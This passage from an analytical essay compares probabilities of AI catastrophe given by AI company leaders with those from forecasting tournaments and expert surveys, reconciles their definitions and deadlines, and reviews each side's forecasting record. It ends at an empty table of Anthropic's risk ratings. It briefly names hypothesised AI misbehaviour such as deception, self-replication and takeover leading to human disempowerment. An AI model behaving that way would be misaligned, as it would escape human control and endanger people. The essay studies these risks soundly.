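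Critics have also objected to the scenarios themselves. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario assumes too much progress, citing an optimistic Wall Street analyst who expects general-purpose household robots only around 2035. Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, describe slow progress as a plateau close to current levels. If the critics are right, some panelists expected less progress than any of the three scenarios described, and the 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100 applies to a world with more capable AI than those panelists thought likely.

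With these reservations, we can use the shares to roughly estimate the unconditional probability the experts give to an AI catastrophe by 2100. If we treat the shares as probabilities and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, the weighted average across the three scenarios is between 4% and 8%. I wouldn't rely much on this estimate, since the shares come from 2025 and an average of medians may not match what any expert believes.

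Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also support the finding about leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth wave, the median expert's year for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The wave's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But Amodei's standard of "almost all humans at almost all things" is not obviously easier, and his date is more than 20 years earlier.

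The institute's comparison on jobs is weaker. Its median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, against 6.8% if past trends continued. The institute contrasts this with Amodei's warning that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. But Amodei was describing a possible outcome, whereas the experts gave a middle estimate, and white-collar job growth is a different measure from the unemployment rate.

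LEAP found no systematic difference between the forecasts of its industry experts and those of its computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP can't show whether company leaders' expectations differ from those of their own staff.

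### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The percentages in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, look far more alarming than LEAP's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years. The panelists came from 37 countries, according to the trade publication IDM (2026), and included academics, policy advisers and people from industry.

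In late 2025, the researchers ran three rounds of a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, under each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further safeguards against AI's risks. In the other scenario, they also adopt pragmatic mitigations.

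Under business as usual, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design, the highest average severity and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. They gave competitive races between developers a 16.6% chance. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

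The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, for example to democracy, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity and one eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold. The financial threshold requires no deaths, and AI-assisted fraud could pass it within a few years if it grows as LEAP's experts expect under rapid progress.

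Nor can a reader add the risks together. Eighteen risks at 10% each would sum to 180%, which is impossible for a single probability. If the risks were separate and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The study's risk categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and a single disaster could fall under several other headings. The study's figures imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

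The lower threshold explains most of the gap between the Delphi panel's estimates and LEAP's, but perhaps not all of it. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. For LEAP's smaller harm event, which has the same $100 billion threshold and requires only 50 deaths, its experts' answers imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave higher figures than that to at least two single risks, dangerous capabilities and competitive races. Its members may have been more worried than LEAP's. The difference could also come from the intangible harms, the assumption that nobody adds safeguards, or the use of means rather than medians.

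The researchers warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They also note that the scale's thresholds may not be equally severe. For example, permanent authoritarian rule and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophic, though permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million.

### A forecasting site and 241 language models

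*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who signs up, had a median date of 2032 for transformative AI in April 2026. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The Metaculus date is much closer to the leaders' expectations than to LEAP's 2050, but the forecast covers only when such AI will arrive, not the probability that it kills anyone. Such sites are also poorly suited to questions about extinction, because forecasters who correctly predict it won't be alive to receive their points. Those who care mainly about their score therefore have an incentive to answer close to zero, whatever they believe.

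Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models ESPAI's general question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers aren't independent judgements, because the models probably learned from much the same human writing, including published expert surveys and perhaps the ESPAI question itself.

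## How far the figures diverge, and in which direction

Amodei's 25% estimate is 66 times the superforecasters' median for extinction, but it equals the median that 59 AI safety leaders gave for extinction or disempowerment in February 2026. Neither comparison is like for like, so the table lists the main figures along with the details that would have to match for a fair comparison.

| Source | Figure | Event | By when | Condition | Statistic | Collected |
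|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | One person | 2025 |
| Musk | 10–20% | AI destroying humanity (Cruz's account) | Not stated | Not stated | One person | Reported 2026 |
| Hubinger (Anthropic staff) | Above 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None | One person | 2026 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median | 2022 |
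| XPT AI experts | 3% | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median | 2022 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2.13% | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | None | Median | 2022 |
| XPT AI experts | 12% | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | None | Median | 2022 |
| ESPAI, 100-year question | 5% | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | None | Median | 2023 |
| ESPAI, general question | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment | Not stated | None | Median | 2024 |
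| ESPAI, general question | 18.3% | Extinction or disempowerment | Not stated | None | Mean | 2024 |
| LEAP experts | 2% | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | Slow progress | Median | 2026 |
| LEAP experts | 10% | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress | Median | 2026 |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | Extinction or disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | Median | 2026 |

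The question to the AI safety leaders didn't mention AI, so their 25% may include some risk from nuclear war or pandemics.

Before any correction, Amodei's 25% is about 66 times the XPT superforecasters' extinction median, 8.3 times the XPT experts', 2.5 times the latest ESPAI median and 1.4 times the latest ESPAI mean. The two XPT groups answered the same question, and the AI experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Proportionally, the superforecasters were therefore about as far below the AI experts as the AI experts were below Amodei.

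Ratios can obscure where most of the gap lies. Amodei's estimate is 24.6 percentage points higher than the superforecasters' and 22 points higher than the AI experts'. Ratios are more useful for comparing how people interpret the evidence. For a government deciding what to spend on prevention, percentage points matter more, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability.

### What the 25% covers

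The simplest correction is to compare Amodei's figure with the XPT's forecasts of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, rather than its forecasts of extinction. That definition is closer to his original 2023 phrase, which described a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. His figure is about twice the AI experts' median for catastrophe and 12 times the superforecasters', compared with 66 times the superforecasters' median for extinction.

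Comparing him with the extinction figures, or with ESPAI, requires a guess about how much of his 25% belongs to the event in the question. He has never said. Suppose four fifths of it does, or two fifths, or a tenth. His like-for-like figure is then 20%, 10% or 2.5%, and the ratios become:

| Compared with | All of it (25%) | Four fifths (20%) | Two fifths (10%) | A tenth (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
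| XPT superforecasters, extinction (0.38%) | 66 | 53 | 26 | 6.6 |
| XPT AI experts, extinction (3%) | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| ESPAI 2024 median (10%) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| ESPAI 2024 mean (18.3%) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

A ratio below 1 means that Amodei is less worried than the panel. He and a panel would agree if extinction's share of his 25% equalled the panel's figure divided by 25%. That share is 1.5% for the XPT superforecasters, 12% for the XPT AI experts, 40% for the ESPAI median and 73% for the ESPAI mean. So he is above the superforecasters unless extinction makes up less than 1.5% of his figure. Whether he is above the typical AI researcher is unclear, because extinction's share could easily be above or below 40%.

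The rows within a column aren't directly comparable, because the XPT rows need the share of a leader's probability that is extinction alone, while the ESPAI rows need the share that is extinction *or* disempowerment, which can't be smaller. Paul Christiano's separate probabilities give some idea of how far apart the two shares might be. His 22% for an AI takeover is about half of his 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future, and his 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover is about a quarter of it. Amodei's proportions may differ, but if they were the same, his 25% would include about 12% for takeover and 6% for a takeover that kills most people, with extinction somewhere below 6%. His takeover figure would then be roughly level with the ESPAI median, and his extinction figure would be less than 16 times that of the XPT superforecasters and less than twice that of the XPT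 AI experts.

Published lists of p(doom) figures compare estimates of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46% and Amodei at 10–25%, which makes Christiano look much more worried than Amodei. If the list used Christiano's estimate for takeover instead, his figure would fall within Amodei's range.

The usual meaning of p(doom) is weak evidence of what Amodei meant, because he answered Axios in his own words. Growiec and Prettner write that individual estimates of p(doom) typically refer to human extinction within the 21st century. If Amodei had accepted the term in that sense, his answer would match the XPT question in both event and date, which would be a reason to leave the ratio of 66 unadjusted.

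Evan Hubinger specified the event when he estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. (A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would shorten the period to about four years. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% over four.) His figure is more than 26 times the XPT superforecasters' median and more than three times the XPT AI experts', even though their forecasts cover nearly eight decades instead of one. Hubinger is a researcher, not a leader, so his figure can't be attributed to Amodei. But it shows that a very large gap can remain even when the estimates are for exactly the same event.

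### Where 25% falls among researchers' answers

The share of respondents who gave an answer at least as high as Amodei's is more informative than the ratio of his estimate to the median, since many respondents also gave answers well above the median. In the 2024 ESPAI round, that share was 26% across the three wordings, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This would put Amodei near the edge of the most worried quarter of AI researchers, which is on the high side but not unusual.

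Where his 25% ranks among researchers' answers depends on how the question was worded. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range of each question, the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the list and the answer three quarters of the way up. On the general question that distance was 19 points. The lower answer must have been between zero and the median of 5%, so the upper one must have been between 19% and 24%, and 25% would have been in the top quarter. On the control question the distance was 29 points, so the upper answer was at least 29% and 25% would have been in the middle half. On the impact question, only one in ten gave the extremely bad outcome 25% or more, so 25% would have been in the top tenth.

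These rankings assume that Amodei's 25% covers only extinction or disempowerment. If those outcomes account for two fifths of it, his comparable figure is 10%, and 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least that. If they account for only a tenth, it is 2.5%, which is lower than most researchers' estimates, since a majority gave at least 5% under every question wording in the 2023 survey.

The same corrections change his rank more among the AI safety leaders. The middle half of them answered between 14% and 50%, so 25% and 20% are both ordinary answers, while 10% would be in the bottom quarter. None of the 59 answered below 5%, so 2.5% would have been the lowest answer in the sample.

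### Can faster progress explain the gap?

Murphy and colleagues note that LEAP's experts expect slower progress than most company leaders do. The experts also think fast progress is more dangerous than slow progress. Perhaps a leader who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe agrees with them about the danger of rapid progress but thinks it is more likely to happen.

LEAP's conditional figures make it possible to test this. Write $w$ for the probability that progress is rapid, and treat all other progress as slow. The chance $P$ that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is then

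$$P = w \times 10\% + (1-w) \times 2\%$$

If $w$ is 23%, the share that LEAP's experts expected to judge progress rapid (which may not be quite the same as a probability), $P$ is 3.8%. $P$ rises to 6% if $w$ is 50%, and to 10% if $w$ is 100%, meaning that rapid progress is certain. $P$ cannot reach 25%, because that would require $w$ to be about 290%.

Medians don't strictly combine in this way, because the median answers to the different questions may come from different people. Take three invented experts:

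| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 2% | 7.4% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 3% | 4.4% |

Putting the medians of the first three columns (20%, 10% and 2%) into the formula gives 3.6%, but the median of the overall risks is 4.9%. The formula's results for values of $w$ between 0 and 100% are therefore rough.

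The 10% ceiling is much firmer. If an expert thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as anything slower, their overall figure can't be higher than their figure for rapid progress. At least half of LEAP's experts gave 10% or less for rapid progress, so on that assumption the median overall figure can't exceed 10%, however likely each expert thinks rapid progress is. This argument also covers the moderate scenario, which the formula leaves out.

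Greater confidence that AI will advance quickly therefore can't, by itself, raise the median LEAP expert's estimate to 25%. The remaining 15 points must come from a broader definition of catastrophe or from more pessimism about what rapid AI would do. A broader definition could account for much of this gap, since Amodei also worries about disempowerment and misuse, either of which could go really badly without reaching LEAP's death toll threshold.

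Others at his company are more pessimistic. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, whereas LEAP's median expert puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 5%, even assuming rapid progress. Extinction is a narrower event and his deadline is earlier, so his figure should be well below the panel's, but it is at least twice as high. One possible explanation is that LEAP's rapid scenario isn't fast enough, since someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may have in mind much more powerful AI than most panelists pictured.

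Unstated assumptions could also inflate Amodei's figure. If his 25% assumed that transformative AI would arrive, it should be multiplied by the probability of its arrival. In the 2023 debate, even the median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields of thought by 2100, which would lower the 25% only to 22.5%. Amodei later described his old figures as unconditional. An unstated assumption that nobody responds to the danger would make a larger difference, but there is no good estimate with which to correct for it.

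### Deadlines and dates

Amodei gave no deadline, while the XPT's forecasts ran only to 2100. Applying that deadline to his estimate would probably change it little, because he expects very powerful AI within a few years. The concerned participants in the 2023 debate, who had similar worries, gave 35% to severe harm from AI before 2100 and only about 4% to the following nine centuries. In ESPAI, adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. Both comparisons suggest that about nine tenths of the risk comes early. Nine tenths of Amodei's 25% is 22.5%, which is 59 times the superforecasters' median for extinction, compared with 66 times for the full 25%.

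Removing the superforecasters' deadline changes the ratio much more. The debate's sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, gave a 7.6% chance of severe harm before 2100 and a 30% chance within a thousand years, about four times as much. If the XPT superforecasters' extinction estimate grew in the same proportion, it would rise from 0.38% to 1.5%, and the ratio would fall to about 17. This calculation is rough, because severe harm covers far more outcomes than extinction and the sceptics weren't typical superforecasters.

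The estimates also differ in age, since the XPT closed almost three years before Amodei spoke to Axios. Comparing figures from the same time removes this difference. The 2023 ESPAI took place in October 2023, the month in which Amodei gave his 10–25% on a podcast. The researchers' median on the general question was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so Amodei's range was two to five times the median and included the mean. By the end of 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, which put the top of Amodei's range at 2.5 times the median, although he hadn't changed his range.

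No published figure gives superforecasters' current estimate of extinction risk. The researchers' mean rose by a factor of about 1.17 between 2022 and 2024. If the superforecasters' median rose by the same factor, it would be about 0.44%, and Amodei's 25% would be 56 times as high. Their median may have risen much more. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate expected a tenfold rise if testers found that AI could survive and spread by itself. A tenfold rise would take the superforecasters' XPT median to 3.8% and reduce the ratio to 6.6, but that is a large change to assume without surveying them again.

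The expert panels give little evidence that estimates have risen sharply since 2022. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's experts answered nearly the same question in 2026, and their overall median can't be above 10%, for the reason given above. LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, so its lower figure doesn't show that any individual became less worried. But readers can't assume that every 2022 figure is too low just because it is old.

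### Which way the gap runs

If their figures are taken at face value, the leaders who name one are more worried than the panels. Amodei's 25% equals the AI safety leaders' median and is above every other panel median in the table for extinction, mass death or disempowerment. The midpoints of his and Musk's ranges, 17.5% and 15%, are also above the ESPAI, XPT and LEAP medians. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Musk at 10–30%, which would put his midpoint at 20%.) The bottom of both ranges, 10%, equals the ESPAI median and LEAP's figure for rapid progress, and is slightly below the XPT AI experts' 12% for mass death.

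The gap with the 2022 superforecasters survives even when all the corrections to the leader's figure push against it. Start from the bottom of Amodei's range, 10%. Assume that only a tenth of that is extinction, that nine tenths of the risk falls before 2100, and that he was taking the arrival of transformative AI for granted:

$$10\% \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.8\%$$

The result, 0.8%, is still about twice the superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38%. Amodei's estimate for extinction by 2100 is therefore probably higher than theirs was, by a factor of anywhere from about 2 to 66. But 0.8% would be below the superforecasters' estimate if they have raised their median tenfold since 2022, or if the question has no deadline and their estimate grows fourfold as a result.

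The claim that these leaders are more worried than AI researchers is much more fragile. It holds for Amodei only if extinction or disempowerment makes up more than two fifths of the probability he gives to things going "really, really badly". Christiano's proportions would put him almost exactly at that threshold. Musk's figure supports the claim a little better because, in Cruz's account, it refers to the destruction of humanity, so there are fewer other outcomes to subtract. But the figure is secondhand, and its lower end only equals the ESPAI median.

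Even after these corrections, 25% is a fairly common answer among people who publish AI research. About a quarter of the 2024 ESPAI respondents put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or higher, and excluding milder disasters from Amodei's figure can only lower it towards theirs. A critic who thinks 25% is absurd is therefore disagreeing with a sizeable minority of the field as well as with Amodei. The figure could still be wrong, and researchers who reply to surveys may be more worried than those who don't.

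Five of the seven leaders gave no percentage, so there is no average leader estimate to compare with a panel's median. The median of all seven would be the fourth-highest figure. If Amodei's and Musk's real estimates are both above the ESPAI median of 10%, the median leader is above it only if at least two of the other five are as well. Altman calls the odds "very low", so he is unlikely to be one of them. At least two of the remaining four would then have to be above 10%, and there is no good evidence that they are.

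It takes much less for the median leader to be above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Two of the five leaders who gave no number would need to put the risk of extinction by 2100 above that figure. Hassabis says the risk is probably not negligible, and Pichai calls the underlying risk "pretty high", though he expects people to reduce it. Both might put it above 0.38%, but neither said which event he had in mind.

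## How well each side has forecast AI so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, and it may never be possible to score a leader's odds that have no deadline. The nearest substitute is each side's record on AI progress, where some forecasts can already be checked. The panels mostly underestimated progress. The leaders' boldest predicted dates were too early, though one leader also badly underestimated his own company's growth. Whether these errors should change anyone's odds of catastrophe depends on why those odds were high or low.

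### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts on the 38 XPT questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities participants gave in 2022 to the results AI later achieved on four tests. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

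| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

About one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, but the superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four of these results, which is harder to excuse. The experts also underestimated AI, but they did better in every row. The product of the four ratios is about 65, meaning the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but language models improved faster than expected in general, which probably raised all the scores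 together. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by only about three to one (the geometric mean of the four ratios).

Other forecasters can look more accurate than they were if they had longer to update. Barnett (2021) posted a question on Metaculus about the best MATH score before 2025. It stayed open until 1 January 2025, when the answer was nearly known, whereas the XPT closed in October 2022. The site shows a community forecast of 95%, and the question resolved at 94.8%.

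Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected more progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and on that subject their forecasts were more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

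Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Those rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. "Nothing changes" would have forecast AI test scores very badly, so a good overall score is weak evidence that someone can forecast AI.

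The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their concern about long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero and not statistically significant. This is a weak test, because the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions on other topics, such as hydrogen prices, and 38 questions are too few to reliably separate good forecasters from lucky ones. People who forecast AI well could still be better judges of AI risk, but the tournament provides no evidence that they are. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

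### LEAP's forecasts

LEAP's panelists had seen much newer systems than the XPT's participants but still underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model of 2026 would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, and that the best score would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

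A reader commented under that post that the test had only 15 problems, which makes the miss look smaller than a score arriving four or five years early. GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five problems, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two, so they were off by about three. When the survey ran, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, which measures the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long they would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 18 days after the survey opened, METR added an early version of Anthropic's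 Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' forecast for FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days, also looks far too low. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and that only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, declared its hardest tier saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The LEAP question covers the three easier tiers, so AI has very probably passed the 2030 forecast already. (Epoch corrected many of the problems in between, so the test isn't quite the one that panelists had in mind.)

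Panelists have since raised their expectations, superforecasters most of all. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8, superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, and the median expert expects it by 2030.

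### Forecasters who already feared AI

The XPT and LEAP results raise the question of whether people who fear AI forecast it better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey about the year ahead. Three quarters put the chance that HLMI, machines that outdo people at every task, would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction above 10%. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

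| For the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
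| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of test scores, and much better than the XPT's, but they covered one year instead of about three. The survey also had no comparison group of sceptics. Within the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, which is more closely related to danger. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These probabilities add up to 1.55 expected rises, but all three ratings rose, so even this worried group underestimated the change. However, OpenAI sets these ratings itself, and a higher rating reflects what the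 company thinks a model could help someone do, not actual harm.

### What the leaders predicted

Leaders are harder to score because nobody gives them a fixed list of questions in advance. People tend to remember bold predictions, and anyone who picks a few afterwards can make a leader look wise or foolish.

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that within twelve it might be writing "essentially all of the code". Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. He didn't make clear whose code he meant, but Anthropic is about the most favourable test of his forecast. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. So even at Anthropic, the share was apparently still below 90% after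 both deadlines. He was still far closer than anyone who expected the share to stay small.

Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025". This forecast is hard to score, since "increasingly likely" could mean 20% or 90%. If he meant that AI would match every person at everything, he was wrong. By April 2026, METR, which is independent of the companies, had found no model that could reliably do software tasks longer than about an hour and a half, which many programmers can do. *Situational Awareness*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, includes a list of predictions in which Musk expects AGI by the end of 2026. If he means roughly the same thing by AGI, his date has slipped by a year.

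Amodei's business plan erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating growth. According to the French outlet Clubic, he said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. These are also the company's own figures. This mistake may be more revealing than his public predictions, because Anthropic had a lot of money at stake.

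Most of the leaders' other dates are still in the future. Amodei forecast systems better than almost all humans by the end of 2027, and Altman forecast AGI by January 2029. Anthropic told the White House science office in March 2025 that by 2027 AI would match the intellectual abilities of "Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines", as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. There is no agreed test for that, so the company and its critics could both claim to have been right. Hassabis's forecast is easier to score, since the forum post lists him at about 50% for AGI by 2030, but a single 50% forecast would get the same score whether or not AGI arrives by then.

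### Predictions that are partly plans

Leaders can help make their own predictions come true. Amodei can raise the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes by telling his engineers to use Claude more. Leaders also decide how much computing power to buy, which abilities to train and when to release a model, and a bold date may attract investors and staff who help meet it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, treats such feedback as one of the problems of forecasting AGI and recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

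Outsiders have to guess what AI companies will decide, and they sometimes guess badly. According to Epoch AI, some respondents to its survey gave low forecasts for the hacking test because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. An OpenAI leader would have had an advantage on either question.

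When an AI company leader predicts what the company will build, the leader is also announcing a plan. A correct prediction shows that the leader knows the company's plans and can carry them out. That advantage doesn't carry over to predicting a catastrophe, because nobody plans one. Similarly, we learn little about whether a construction company's bridges will fall down from its record of opening them on time. Leaders do know more than outsiders about some plans that affect the danger, such as how much the company will spend on safety and whether it would slow down. That knowledge could improve their risk estimates, but a record of predicting dates correctly doesn't show that it has.

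### From speed to danger

Someone who underestimated the speed of AI progress should raise a low extinction estimate to the extent that it depended on slow progress. For example, suppose two hypothetical forecasters both start at the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, and recent progress then leads both to raise their probability of fast progress from 10% to 90%. Each overall figure in the table is the average of a forecaster's extinction estimates under fast and slow progress, weighted by the probability of each.

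| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction if progress is fast | 3% | 0.5% |
| Extinction if progress is slow | 0.09% | 0.37% |
| Overall, when fast progress is 10% likely | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Overall, when fast progress is 90% likely | 2.7% | 0.49% |

A and B both underestimated how fast AI would progress. A should now be about seven times as worried as before, because A had been reassured by the expectation of slow progress. B's level of worry should barely change, because B was reassured by something else, such as a belief that people can control even very capable AI.

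LEAP's median expert resembles A, since that expert's odds of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The XPT superforecasters are harder to place because they didn't give conditional estimates. The best evidence of how they would respond comes from the sceptics in the 2023 debate, most of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics already expected AI to overtake people in nearly all intellectual work by 2100, so higher test scores would only make them expect this sooner. But they also expected AI to spread slowly through the economy. AI companies' revenue is better evidence of that spread than test scores are, and it grew much faster than even the worried forecasters in Epoch's survey expected. This gives the sceptics some reason to raise their estimates, but neither test scores nor revenue address their other reasons for keeping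 them low, such as doubting that AI would acquire a goal of killing people.

The superforecasters gave probabilities of 2.3% and 7.2% to events that then happened. This suggests overconfidence, and their 0.38% estimate for extinction may also be too low, whatever their reasons for it. That is a fair worry about their AI forecasts. But the XPT also included many unlikely events that participants dismissed and that didn't happen, which is partly why predicting "nothing changes" scored so well. Extinction might be more like those events than like a test score, and 38 questions are too few to settle which comparison is right.

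Being right about the speed of AI progress also doesn't show that someone is right about its danger. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict the effects on society if AI progress sped up. METR's reason for the survey was that some people expect such an acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. LEAP's superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact, but about 70% of them told the institute in 2026 that AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive.

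The leaders disagree in the same way. Altman and Amodei both forecast extremely capable AI by January 2029, but Altman calls the odds of extinction "very low" and Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. If such AI arrives by then, both will have been right about the timing, but that won't help determine whose view of the danger is more accurate.

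## What the companies' own risk documents say

Amodei was giving a personal answer on stage when he said 25%. When Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk as a company in February 2026, it used ratings such as "very low" rather than percentages, and mainly assessed models it already had. OpenAI's main safety framework sorts models by what they can do, not by the probability of catastrophe. The grimmest language in a company document is in the papers Anthropic filed to sell shares, which mention "existential risks to humanity" but, as far as press accounts show, give no odds.

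### Anthropic's four ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, is its first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI. The report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and the company planned to publish a new one every three to six months. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Unlike the XPT and LEAP definitions, this one doesn't specify a death toll.

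| Threat | How it could lead to catastrophe | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
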